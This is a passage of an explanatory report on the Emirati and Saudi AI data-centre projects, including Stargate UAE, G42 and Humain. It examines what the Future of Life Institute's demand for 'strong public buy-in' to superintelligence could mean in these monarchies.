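# Gulf monarchies, frontier AI computing and the demand for public consent to superintelligence

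## The public-support condition and why the Gulf is a hard case

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two oil-exporting monarchies on the Persian Gulf, are building very large artificial intelligence (AI) data centres with American companies. The best-known Emirati project is Stargate UAE, a computing site in Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a partner. Saudi Arabia is building through Humain, a state-owned AI company. Both countries also train their own AI models. A campaign that began in the United States calls on governments to ban the most powerful kind of AI until, among other conditions, the public has agreed to it. Emiratis and Saudis do not choose their rulers, so it is unclear what would count as their agreement.

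Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Builders often state it as the electric power a site can draw, in megawatts (MW) or, for the biggest sites, gigawatts (GW). Developers use compute for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model for its users. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh concerns at least two governments. The host state is the country where the building stands. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer or chip supplier as a company, which for OpenAI or the chip designer Nvidia is the United States.

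### The Statement and its two conditions

The campaign's central text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The thirty-word statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that the development will be safe and controllable, and there must be "strong public buy-in". A short preamble contains the description of superintelligence given above and lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

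Even the Institute's definition of superintelligence has varied. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. That is a lower threshold than "essentially all", and a government that wrote the ban into law would have to choose between them.

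The first signatories were a deliberately odd mixture. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They also included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whose presence Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* attributes to the organisers' wish to reach Donald Trump's supporters. Castanet names Google, OpenAI and Meta as the letter's targets, but no Gulf company.

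Most of the signatures came early. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit behind an earlier letter on extinction risk, then reported more than 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 by its next newsletter. On 26 July 2026 the Statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main site showed 134,015 in June 2026. It is not clear why the two figures differ, and the lower one is safer to use. Either count is poor evidence of public opinion, because people who sign a petition select themselves.

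The first condition depends on scientists and the second on the public, so one could be met without the other. Researchers might agree that a system is controllable while the public still rejects it, for example because of its effect on jobs or the power it would give its owner. The public might also want a system while researchers still disagree about whether it can be controlled. The ban would stay in place in both cases. Signatories differ in how much weight they give the second condition. Russell called the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers only the first. Bengio named both, and wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in the decisions.

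The second condition, strong public buy-in, is still being demanded after the launch. In March 2026 a coalition backed by American trade unions, religious groups and campaign organisations issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the demand for both scientific consensus and strong public buy-in, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Alex Sobel, a British MP, has since introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, on 8 September 2026, and Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced one in the United States, as the campaigner Andrea Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, has circulated a draft bill in Congress, and some campaigners have drafted treaties. Strong public buy-in may therefore need a legal definition fairly soon.

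### What the American poll measured

The Institute released a poll with the Statement as evidence that public buy-in is missing. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them through text messages and a survey panel. The firm weighted the answers to match the national population and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

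Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" as "AI systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intend to build it. It added that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. Bryson Gillette then sorted people by how they thought such AI should be developed:

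| Pollster's label | Views it covers | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Not bought in | Never, or only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 64% |
| Ambiguous | Views that fit neither of the other labels | 16% |
| Bought in | Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The 64% figure in the Future of Life Institute's public summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), combines people who think such AI "should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable" with those who would never allow it. The summary also reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development".

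The 64% figure combines two groups with different views. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of Americans want superhuman AI never to be developed, which leaves 34% who would wait for confirmation that it is safe. Hardin's press release presents all 64% as people who want to wait for scientific agreement.

The 5% are the people who chose "as quickly as possible", an answer the Institute decided to call the status quo. "Normal business processes" could equally be read as describing how AI companies operate today, in which case support for the status quo was about 11% (the 16% who were supportive, less the 5% who wanted the fastest development), which is still very low. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but his 95% includes people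 who were undecided, gave ambiguous answers or were content with normal business, as well as opponents.

A bigger limitation here is that the answers in the 64% concern safety and control, which is the Statement's first condition. Nobody in that group had to say whether the public should hold a veto once the scientists were satisfied. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complained at the launch that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK", and said that the Institute had asked. But its poll covered 2,000 people, all in the United States, where most of the developers are based. It did not measure opinion in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

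### What "strong public buy-in" leaves open

The Statement does not tie "public" to any country. The word could mean "humanity" (Aguirre's term), the citizens of the developer's home state, or the people who live in the host state.

The word "strong" has no number attached either, and the choice of number matters. Suppose scientists confirmed safety, and this won over every American who was waiting for that confirmation and every ambiguous one too. On the 2025 answers, support would then reach about 66% (34 plus 16 plus 16), which is a simple majority but just short of two-thirds and well short of three-quarters. Support could go higher only by winning over some of the people who now say "never" or the few who gave no clear answer.

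The level of public support also depends on how it is measured. A poll, a referendum, an election fought on the issue and a vote in parliament can all give different answers, and so can two polls. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of current AI and found that 72% of those who scored high were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. Yet 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, so "informed opinion" depends on whether "informed" means scoring well on a test or working in the field. Some 67% of Americans thought superhuman AI would be developed, and a careless pollster could mistake resignation for consent. Companies can also try to create the support they need. In a remark quoted by thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing colleagues there argue that they had to "sell the public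 on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or the public would not let them build it.

Somebody would also have to declare the public-support condition met. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, national regulators a close second and the companies fourth. Scientists are a natural choice for certifying that a system is safe, but they have no special standing to declare that a population has agreed to it.

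The Statement also has no provision for withdrawing public support. "Not lifted before" sets a threshold that has to be met only once. On a literal reading, a single favourable month would meet it, and the public could not restore the ban by changing its mind a year later. A right to withdraw support would matter most during development, because withdrawal may have little effect once a superintelligent system exists.

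Defenders of the Statement would reply that its thirty words were never meant to settle any of this. In thezvi's view, its purpose was to show people who oppose a rush to superintelligence how many others do too, with detailed policy to come later. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had objected that any workable version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign, and that enforcing it might require a global body with dangerous powers. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

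Tegmark's comparison works quite well for the first condition but less well for the second, public buy-in. Campaigners against child labour could leave the definitions to a legislature, and everyone knew which one was responsible. A definition of public buy-in must also settle who has the authority to speak for the public. (A reader commenting under thezvi's post objected more bluntly that no technology from fire to cellphones has ever met both conditions.) A country with free elections at least has a default answer, because parliament speaks for the voters and they can replace it if it badly misrepresents them.

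### How the UAE and Saudi Arabia take decisions

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the highest authority in the state, and choose the president from among themselves. They have always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil. Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan has been president since 2022. Under the constitution, the council's substantive decisions need five of the seven votes, including Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's. Each emirate also controls its own natural resources and much of its own economic policy, so decisions about a large project in Abu Dhabi are mainly made by that emirate. There are no political parties, and the only federal assembly with any elected members can only advise. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties,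 gave the UAE 18 points out of 100 in its 2025 report and classed it as "Not Free".

Saudi Arabia has a single ruling family, and power there is more concentrated. Its Basic Law, which King Fahd issued by decree in 1992, reserves the throne for descendants of the kingdom's founder. The king appoints and dismisses ministers, and laws and treaties take effect by royal decree. King Salman has reigned since 2015, but his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, runs the government day to day and has been prime minister since 2022. The kingdom holds no national elections and permits no political parties, and the king appoints every member of its consultative council. Freedom House's 2025 score for Saudi Arabia was 9 out of 100, and it also rated the country "Not Free".

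Emiratis and Saudis may support what their governments are building, and they may well be keener on AI than Americans are. But elections are the usual test of public support, and neither country has one that could prove its rulers wrong if they announced that their people supported superintelligence.

The data centres complicate this because the people who live nearest to them are in one country, while their most important users are governed by the law of another. American voters can replace the legislators who regulate OpenAI and set the terms for exporting advanced chips, but they have no say in how the host state is run. A resident of Abu Dhabi who objects to what an American developer does there cannot vote out the ruler who approved the site or the Congress that writes the laws governing the developer.

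## The Emirati projects: G42 and Stargate UAE

### Who controls G42

G42, the AI company that leads the Abu Dhabi project, started there in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls it. He is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs the board of the government's Artificial Intelligence Council, so an official who wanted to block a G42 project would have to overrule him.

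G42 does much of its work through subsidiaries. Khazna Data Centres is building the site intended for OpenAI. Core42 sells cloud computing. Its government service runs on Microsoft's Azure and supports more than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026). Inception42 develops AI products for large organisations.

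G42 used equipment from Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and people in Washington worried that American technology could reach China through it. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

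In 2025 the state made a similar commitment, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, Reuters reported. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, told a conference in May 2026 that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Microsoft has also increased its spending in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a rather promotional article, puts the company's total investment there from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including more than $7.9 billion planned for 2026 to 2029.

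### The agreement of May 2025

The UAE–US AI Campus became public during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. About a week later, on 22 May, six companies announced that they would build Stargate UAE inside it. The president attended the announcement, and so did Sheikh Tahnoon and the crown princes of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The official account, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), sets out the roles:

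- G42 builds the cluster.
- OpenAI and Oracle, an American database and cloud company, operate it.
- Nvidia supplies the computing systems, from its Grace Blackwell GB300 line.
- Cisco provides networking and security.
- SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, takes part without any specific task.

OpenAI's position is unusual because it would both develop the models and help operate the site, and it would also be a tenant if it signed a lease. A prohibition on superintelligence could bind a company in any of these roles, but it might not bind G42 if it applied only to developers.

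The agreement also commits Emirati money to American data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the project the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want their own AI capacity. It describes the programme as "rooted in democratic values" and coordinated with the US government. That is an odd description of a deal with an absolute monarchy, unless the democratic values are meant to be those of the United States.

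OpenAI openly presents Stargate as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity" in the service of artificial general intelligence. The partners' announcement in Abu Dhabi emphasized inference more, with fast responses for nearby users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the cluster would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models. Al Otaiba has claimed the infrastructure could serve roughly half the world's population.

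### Campus, cluster and first phase

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within the planned 5 GW campus, though press reports often use the name for projects of very different sizes. Khazna is building the cluster in five phases and started with 200 MW.

| Project | Planned capacity | Share of the campus | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | 100% | Under construction, with a new layout under discussion |
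| Stargate UAE cluster | 1 GW | 20% | Under construction; in October 2025 Khazna aimed to finish within three years |
| First phase of the cluster | 200 MW | 4% | Due in the last quarter of 2026; no confirmed start |

Reports also differ on what "first phase" means. Some use it for the whole 1 GW cluster (as the first phase of the campus) and others for the 200 MW. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) cites officials who said in June 2026 that a first phase of 500 MW would come online by the end of the year. The 200 MW figure is much better supported, because the companies have used it since May 2025 and Khazna repeated it in the autumn of 2026. Zawya's article also places Trump's 2025 visit in 2026, which is a reason to be careful with its other details.

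OpenAI is involved only in the cluster. G42 was talking to other large American cloud companies about the remaining 4 GW in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Four-fifths of the campus could therefore go to tenants unconnected to OpenAI.

The published costs are fairly easy to reconcile, although they look contradictory. The partners gave no price in May 2025, as IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* noted at the time. In January 2026 the Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the project would cost more than $30 billion. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* attached that figure to a 5 GW "Stargate UAE" and compared it with an earlier estimate in the $20 billion range. Reuters and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*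 (2026) both give $30 billion as the cost of the 1 GW cluster alone.

The $30 billion almost certainly covers only the 1 GW cluster. If it paid for all 5 GW, each gigawatt would cost only $6 billion, whereas IEEE ComSoc put similar projects to the 1 GW cluster in the United States at well over $10 billion. The full campus would therefore cost far more than $30 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, it would come to roughly $150 billion, though later phases may use different chips and buildings.

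The two published figures for the site's area are harder to reconcile. The official announcement and Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, gave 10 square miles, or about 26 square kilometres. Cabral and The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gave 19.2 square kilometres. Both figures must refer to the campus, since a single 1 GW cluster would not need that much land. The smaller figure may leave out part of the site, such as the planned science park, but that is a guess.

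A campus on this scale would affect people who never use its services. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The official plan is to supply it from nuclear, solar and gas plants. Decisions about the campus and household electricity would therefore be linked, whatever Emiratis think of superintelligence.

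### Whether the first phase is running

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the first 200 MW had started running. Khazna's latest target was the end of that month.

The partners originally promised only that the first phase would go live in 2026. In October 2025 G42 said that construction was on course for that, and that it had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*. Two months later Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, was more specific and said that the 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. In May 2026 Al Otaiba said that the first advanced chips had reached the UAE and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon". (He did not say that anyone had installed the chips at the campus.)

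The third quarter then passed, and Khazna now gives the fourth quarter as its target, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report that the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية carried in Arabic. Khazna was still giving that date in late October, when Zanon wrote that the project's progress was unclear. On 2 December, Gulf News' *Pioneering AI* quoted an entrepreneur who praised Stargate UAE as proof of how quickly the country turns ambition into reality. The article did not mention that the computers were running, although a celebration of the country's national day would have been a natural place to do so. This is weak evidence, because a site can start operating in stages and without an announcement, but a delay of a few months is the most likely explanation.

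In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the Stargate UAE site and that the deal "appears to be stalled", in an article republished as Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI had scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the brand from newer projects, and that the Abu Dhabi campus had stopped using the name for its first phase.

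The companies' public statements leave open whether OpenAI has a lease. G42 told Reuters in September that work on the campus was "progressing as planned". OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities". Khazna said it had seen no drop in customers' demand or confidence. All of this could be true without a lease, because G42 can keep building while the two sides negotiate. In late October, EnterpriseAM still described OpenAI and Oracle as the future operators, but it was repeating the 2025 plan, not reporting a signed contract. OpenAI's November agreements with Abu Dhabi, as reported, cover the use of its models and not the rental of the site.

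Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, such projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers in it. But Abu Dhabi might find other tenants or use the capacity itself. A prohibition that named OpenAI would then not cover the site, so campaigners who want to restrict it would need a rule that applies to the computing capacity, whoever uses it.

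### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, made the Gulf's data centres military targets. Iran responded with missiles and drones against neighbours that host American forces. On 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Amazon later reported that in the early days of the war Iranian drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE, and a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain.

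These sites belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, and were not part of Stargate UAE. They ran ordinary services for businesses, and the damage quickly affected people with no particular interest in AI. The Journal reported that banking apps went down. Liu and Eadicicco (2026), in *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions*, describe interrupted websites and app outages, and say Amazon had to help customers move their work to other regions. They also report Iranian threats against technology linked to Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 possible corporate targets, including G42.

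In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map, purportedly of the construction site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged the same month. In July satellite images showed damage at two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them. A spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards described the target as an important enemy centre for processing information, according to Prensa Libre's *Medio Oriente mantiene su apuesta por los centros de datos*.

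In September Amazon acknowledged that it could not restore service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE. It had also run out of ways to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved elsewhere before the region went offline. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, renewed the threats. He announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who cooperate with AI companies that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it, and warned regional governments and funds not to give such companies finance, equity, land or energy.

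The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists dangers from the technology itself. The Amazon strikes show a more immediate danger for people in a host state, who can lose services or come under attack because of the companies their government has invited in. That danger exists whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. An Emirati could be relaxed about advanced AI and still object to having data centres nearby. Such an objection therefore doesn't imply opposition to superintelligence, nor does enthusiasm for AI imply acceptance of the military risk.

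### A new layout and an undisclosed location

The strikes soon led the Emirati authorities to reconsider the campus, according to six people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters on 11 September 2026. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres spread across the UAE. Officials are also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, facilities inside mountains. Other likely measures include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power.

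The first phase would continue at its existing site with some added protection against air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the new layout, but said the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review", in line with the requirements of critical infrastructure of this size. That is consistent with a redesign, though a company could say the same about almost any large project.

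Data centres are expensive to protect. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that they are "soft targets", large industrial buildings that anyone can find on Google Maps and that are hard to defend against drones. He has opposed American AI data centres in the region since before the war, so he is not a neutral observer of their economics. But it is hard to dispute his basic point that every dollar spent on air defence makes the compute less profitable.

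Dispersing the data centres would change who has a say. The country's mountains are mostly in the north and north-east, in emirates such as Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. If G42 built there, Abu Dhabi would need the cooperation of those emirates' rulers. More people would also live near a data centre that Iran might want to hit.

Two people confirmed to Reuters that the first site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, a location that was not publicly known. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. The Iranian video had shown the site on a map five months earlier, so an enemy's threat may have been the only way for people in Abu Dhabi to learn where their country's best-known AI project was.

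The war cannot fully explain this secrecy, because construction began in 2025, before the war started. A government under missile attack does have good reason not to publish the location of critical infrastructure, and the thousands of construction workers knew where the site was. Secrecy also weakens any claim that the public has accepted the project. If a pollster had asked people in Abu Dhabi in 2025 whether they supported Stargate UAE, many might have said yes without knowing that it was going up beside a military base, so the poll would have measured support for a national AI project in general rather than for the one under construction.

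### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi is growing, whatever the state of the lease. On 2 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, who then watched the signing of four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the terms of the agreements with the government, Mubadala and Inception42. *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (UA.News, 2026) describes the one with the state oil company, ADNOC.

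Under the agreement with the Abu Dhabi government, a set of its policies and regulations is converted into a form that AI systems can read. OpenAI's models then help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules. A pilot for food imports is already running. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it.

Under the second agreement, Mubadala will work with OpenAI and Inception42 on investment analysis, including finding opportunities and assessing risk. The agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI has the widest public reach. For five years, the two companies will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE and build products together for large organisations.

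Under an agreement with OpenAI and G42, the oil company ADNOC will use an OpenAI platform called Frontier to connect work that separate teams may now do with different software, from studying oilfields to transporting and selling the oil. ADNOC expects to prepare comprehensive field plans in hours rather than months. Its specialists will keep control of important decisions.

None of this is superintelligence, and officials who use a model to check food-import papers have not endorsed building it. The agreements may still matter for a future prohibition, because they make OpenAI a supplier to the government that would have to enforce the ban in Abu Dhabi. The government pilot also shows that OpenAI can operate in the country without Stargate UAE, because its models already run on chips in local data centres through what the company calls its local inference service.

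Abu Dhabi's financial interest in OpenAI may grow as well. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If Abu Dhabi's state funds join, its government would have a financial stake in any decision on whether to stop OpenAI's most ambitious work.

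## The Saudi projects: Humain and its partners

Saudi Arabia started later than the UAE and has put most of its AI plans into one company, Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the company in May 2025 and chairs it. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the Japanese phone network Rakuten Mobile. Humain builds data centres, rents out compute, makes AI models (including ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic) and sells AI applications to businesses and government bodies.

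Humain has two shareholders, and the Saudi state controls both. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds 51%. Aramco, the state oil company, completed its purchase of the other 49% on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. Aramco is paying $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports that Aramco plans to use Humain's services across its own operations.

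Aramco's shares trade on the Saudi stock exchange, so private investors indirectly own a small stake in Humain, but they cannot outvote the state. The crown prince also chairs the PIF, so officials are no more able to block a Humain project than a G42 one.

### What is running, under construction and announced

Humain often announces projects, but most of the announced capacity does not exist yet. The table shows the projects' status in early December 2026.

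| Project | Size | Stage | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Cisco systems | Undisclosed | Running | Announced on 31 August 2026 |
| Humain's cloud service on Nvidia chips | Undisclosed | Running | Launched around the start of September 2026 |
| Data centre by the Saudi contractor MIS | 250 MW | Building contract in execution | Completion date unclear |
| First part of the Neom site | 100 MW | Under construction since August 2026 | Due in 2028, perhaps partly in late 2027 |
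| Nvidia expansion | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Announced in October 2026, partly subject to final agreements | 14 MW from the last quarter of 2026, 70 MW from mid-2027 |
| Together AI site | 250 MW | Announced in August 2026 | First chips due by November 2026 |
| Amazon AI zone | Up to 50 MW | Announced | Due to start in the first half of 2027 and reach full size by 2028 |
| xAI site | Over 500 MW | Framework agreement of November 2025 | None |
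| Company-wide targets | 3 GW, then over 6 GW | Target | 2030 and 2034 |

Adding these sizes together would be misleading because some projects are buildings and others are batches of chips that will go into buildings, so the same megawatt can be counted twice. For example, the MIS contract and the Together AI site are both 250 MW, and it is unclear whether they are the same data centre.

It is hard to judge how much computing capacity Humain already has running. The National reported an announcement by Humain, Cisco and the chip designer AMD that their joint system was serving customers in the kingdom and abroad. They plan to install up to 1 GW by 2030. Humain's cloud service on Nvidia chips already handles work for Saudi government bodies and companies, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Neither report gives the capacity in megawatts. *Saudi's Humain turns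 to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) cites official figures that put the total capacity of Saudi data centres at 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. Humain's AI systems are probably a small part of that.

The Nvidia expansion is also fairly modest at 84 MW, less than half of the 200 MW that Khazna is building as the first phase of Stargate UAE. The first 14 MW, about 6,000 chips, is for Humain's own cloud. The remaining 70 MW would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, but the companies told The National that this part still depended on final agreements.

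Plans for a data centre at Neom, a vast state development on the Red Sea coast, have shrunk. Humain is working with the Saudi data-centre developer DataVolt at Oxagon, Neom's industrial zone. In February 2025 DataVolt and Neom agreed on a first phase of 1.5 GW, to be operating by 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*. The companies now expect 100 MW in 2028, as part of a 360 MW phase, and 1.5 GW is now the planned size of the whole campus. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* notes that Neom as a whole has also cut back because of cost overruns and low oil prices in recent years.

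Humain now aims for 3 GW by 2030, up from the 1.9 GW target that Hancock still gave in September 2026. Amin wants 1.7 GW in 2027, more than three and a half times what the whole country had in early 2026. The dated projects in the table fall far short of that. He may be counting sites with secured power as well as working computers, but otherwise the target looks unrealistic. MEED reported that Humain invited bids in May 2026 for infrastructure at a separate 6 GW campus in east Riyadh, but a tender is a very early step.

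### xAI and Amazon

The xAI project is the most relevant to a ban on superintelligence. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, announced it at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). The partners said the main site would exceed 500 MW and be used for "training, running, and scaling frontier-level AI systems", in the wording of MPost's *HUMAIN And xAI Sign Agreement To Build 500MW Hyperscale GPU Data Centers* (2025). They also agreed to deploy Grok across Saudi Arabia, including in public institutions.

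Little seems to have happened since. The companies had not revealed a location when *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2025) described the plan, and a year later there was no public sign that construction had started, though work could have begun unannounced. Because a framework agreement leaves the binding terms for later, the xAI site is best treated as a declared intention.

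Amazon has two separate Saudi projects. The first is a cloud region, a group of data centres for ordinary business customers, which was due to open in December 2026. Amazon announced it in March 2024, along with a pledge to invest more than $5.3 billion in the kingdom. The second is an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with Humain, for training and inference. An Amazon executive said it was coming in the first half of 2027, according to Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships*.

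Amazon's two descriptions of the AI Zone do not match. In November 2025 Amazon said the zone would hold up to 150,000 AI chips, some from Nvidia and some of its own Trainium design. In August 2026 it gave the zone's size as up to 50 MW by 2028. *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (Rijo, 2026) treats the two figures as the same capacity in different units. But 50 MW shared among 150,000 chips is about 330 watts each, including cooling, whereas Humain's October agreement with Nvidia allows roughly 3,100 watts per chip. At that rate, 50 MW would run about 16,000 chips. Trainium chips need less power, but almost certainly not that much less. Amazon has either cut the project or given only the size of its first part.

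### The foreign tenants

Some of Humain's foreign tenants use its compute for work that has little to do with superintelligence. Luma AI, a Californian video-generation company, told Semafor that it would use Saudi compute for inference. TelecomTV reported that Adobe is moving some of its data captioning onto Humain's systems.

Together AI, a cloud company in San Francisco, could be a much larger user. It rents out computing and runs open-source models for other businesses. Its planned 250 MW site would offer both training and inference, according to its announcement with Humain. The company expects the site to have 120,000 chips, with the first 7,000 due by November 2026, Techstrong.it reported.

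Opposition to data centres in the United States was one of Together AI's reasons for going to Saudi Arabia. Its chief executive, Vipul Prakash, said that American communities increasingly "don't want data centers in their backyards", and that cancellations and moratoriums were limiting US capacity. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* also cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area and 7% strongly favoured them.

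The poll did not cover superintelligence, but Together AI's move shows that withholding local consent in one country can push compute into another where residents have much less power to refuse. A public-support condition that covered only Americans would have the same weakness.

Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Neom, starting in the last quarter of 2027. It would install Nvidia systems there to serve its own customers worldwide, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. DataVolt would own and operate the site, EnterpriseAM reported. Only Nebius's customers could therefore say what they were using the chips for, and the announcement does not include their names or plans.

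The companies have not named the American client in the October agreement with Nvidia. The client is due to get 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems from June 2027, which would be about 15,000 chips. The companies say the chips are for "advanced AI workloads", which could mean training or inference.

Humain also has agreements with Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, though TelecomTV gives no capacity for either. The announcements usually give a maximum size and often a type of chip, but seldom identify the models a tenant will train. A Saudi citizen could read them all without learning whether anyone in the country was working towards superintelligence.

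### How Humain pays for expansion

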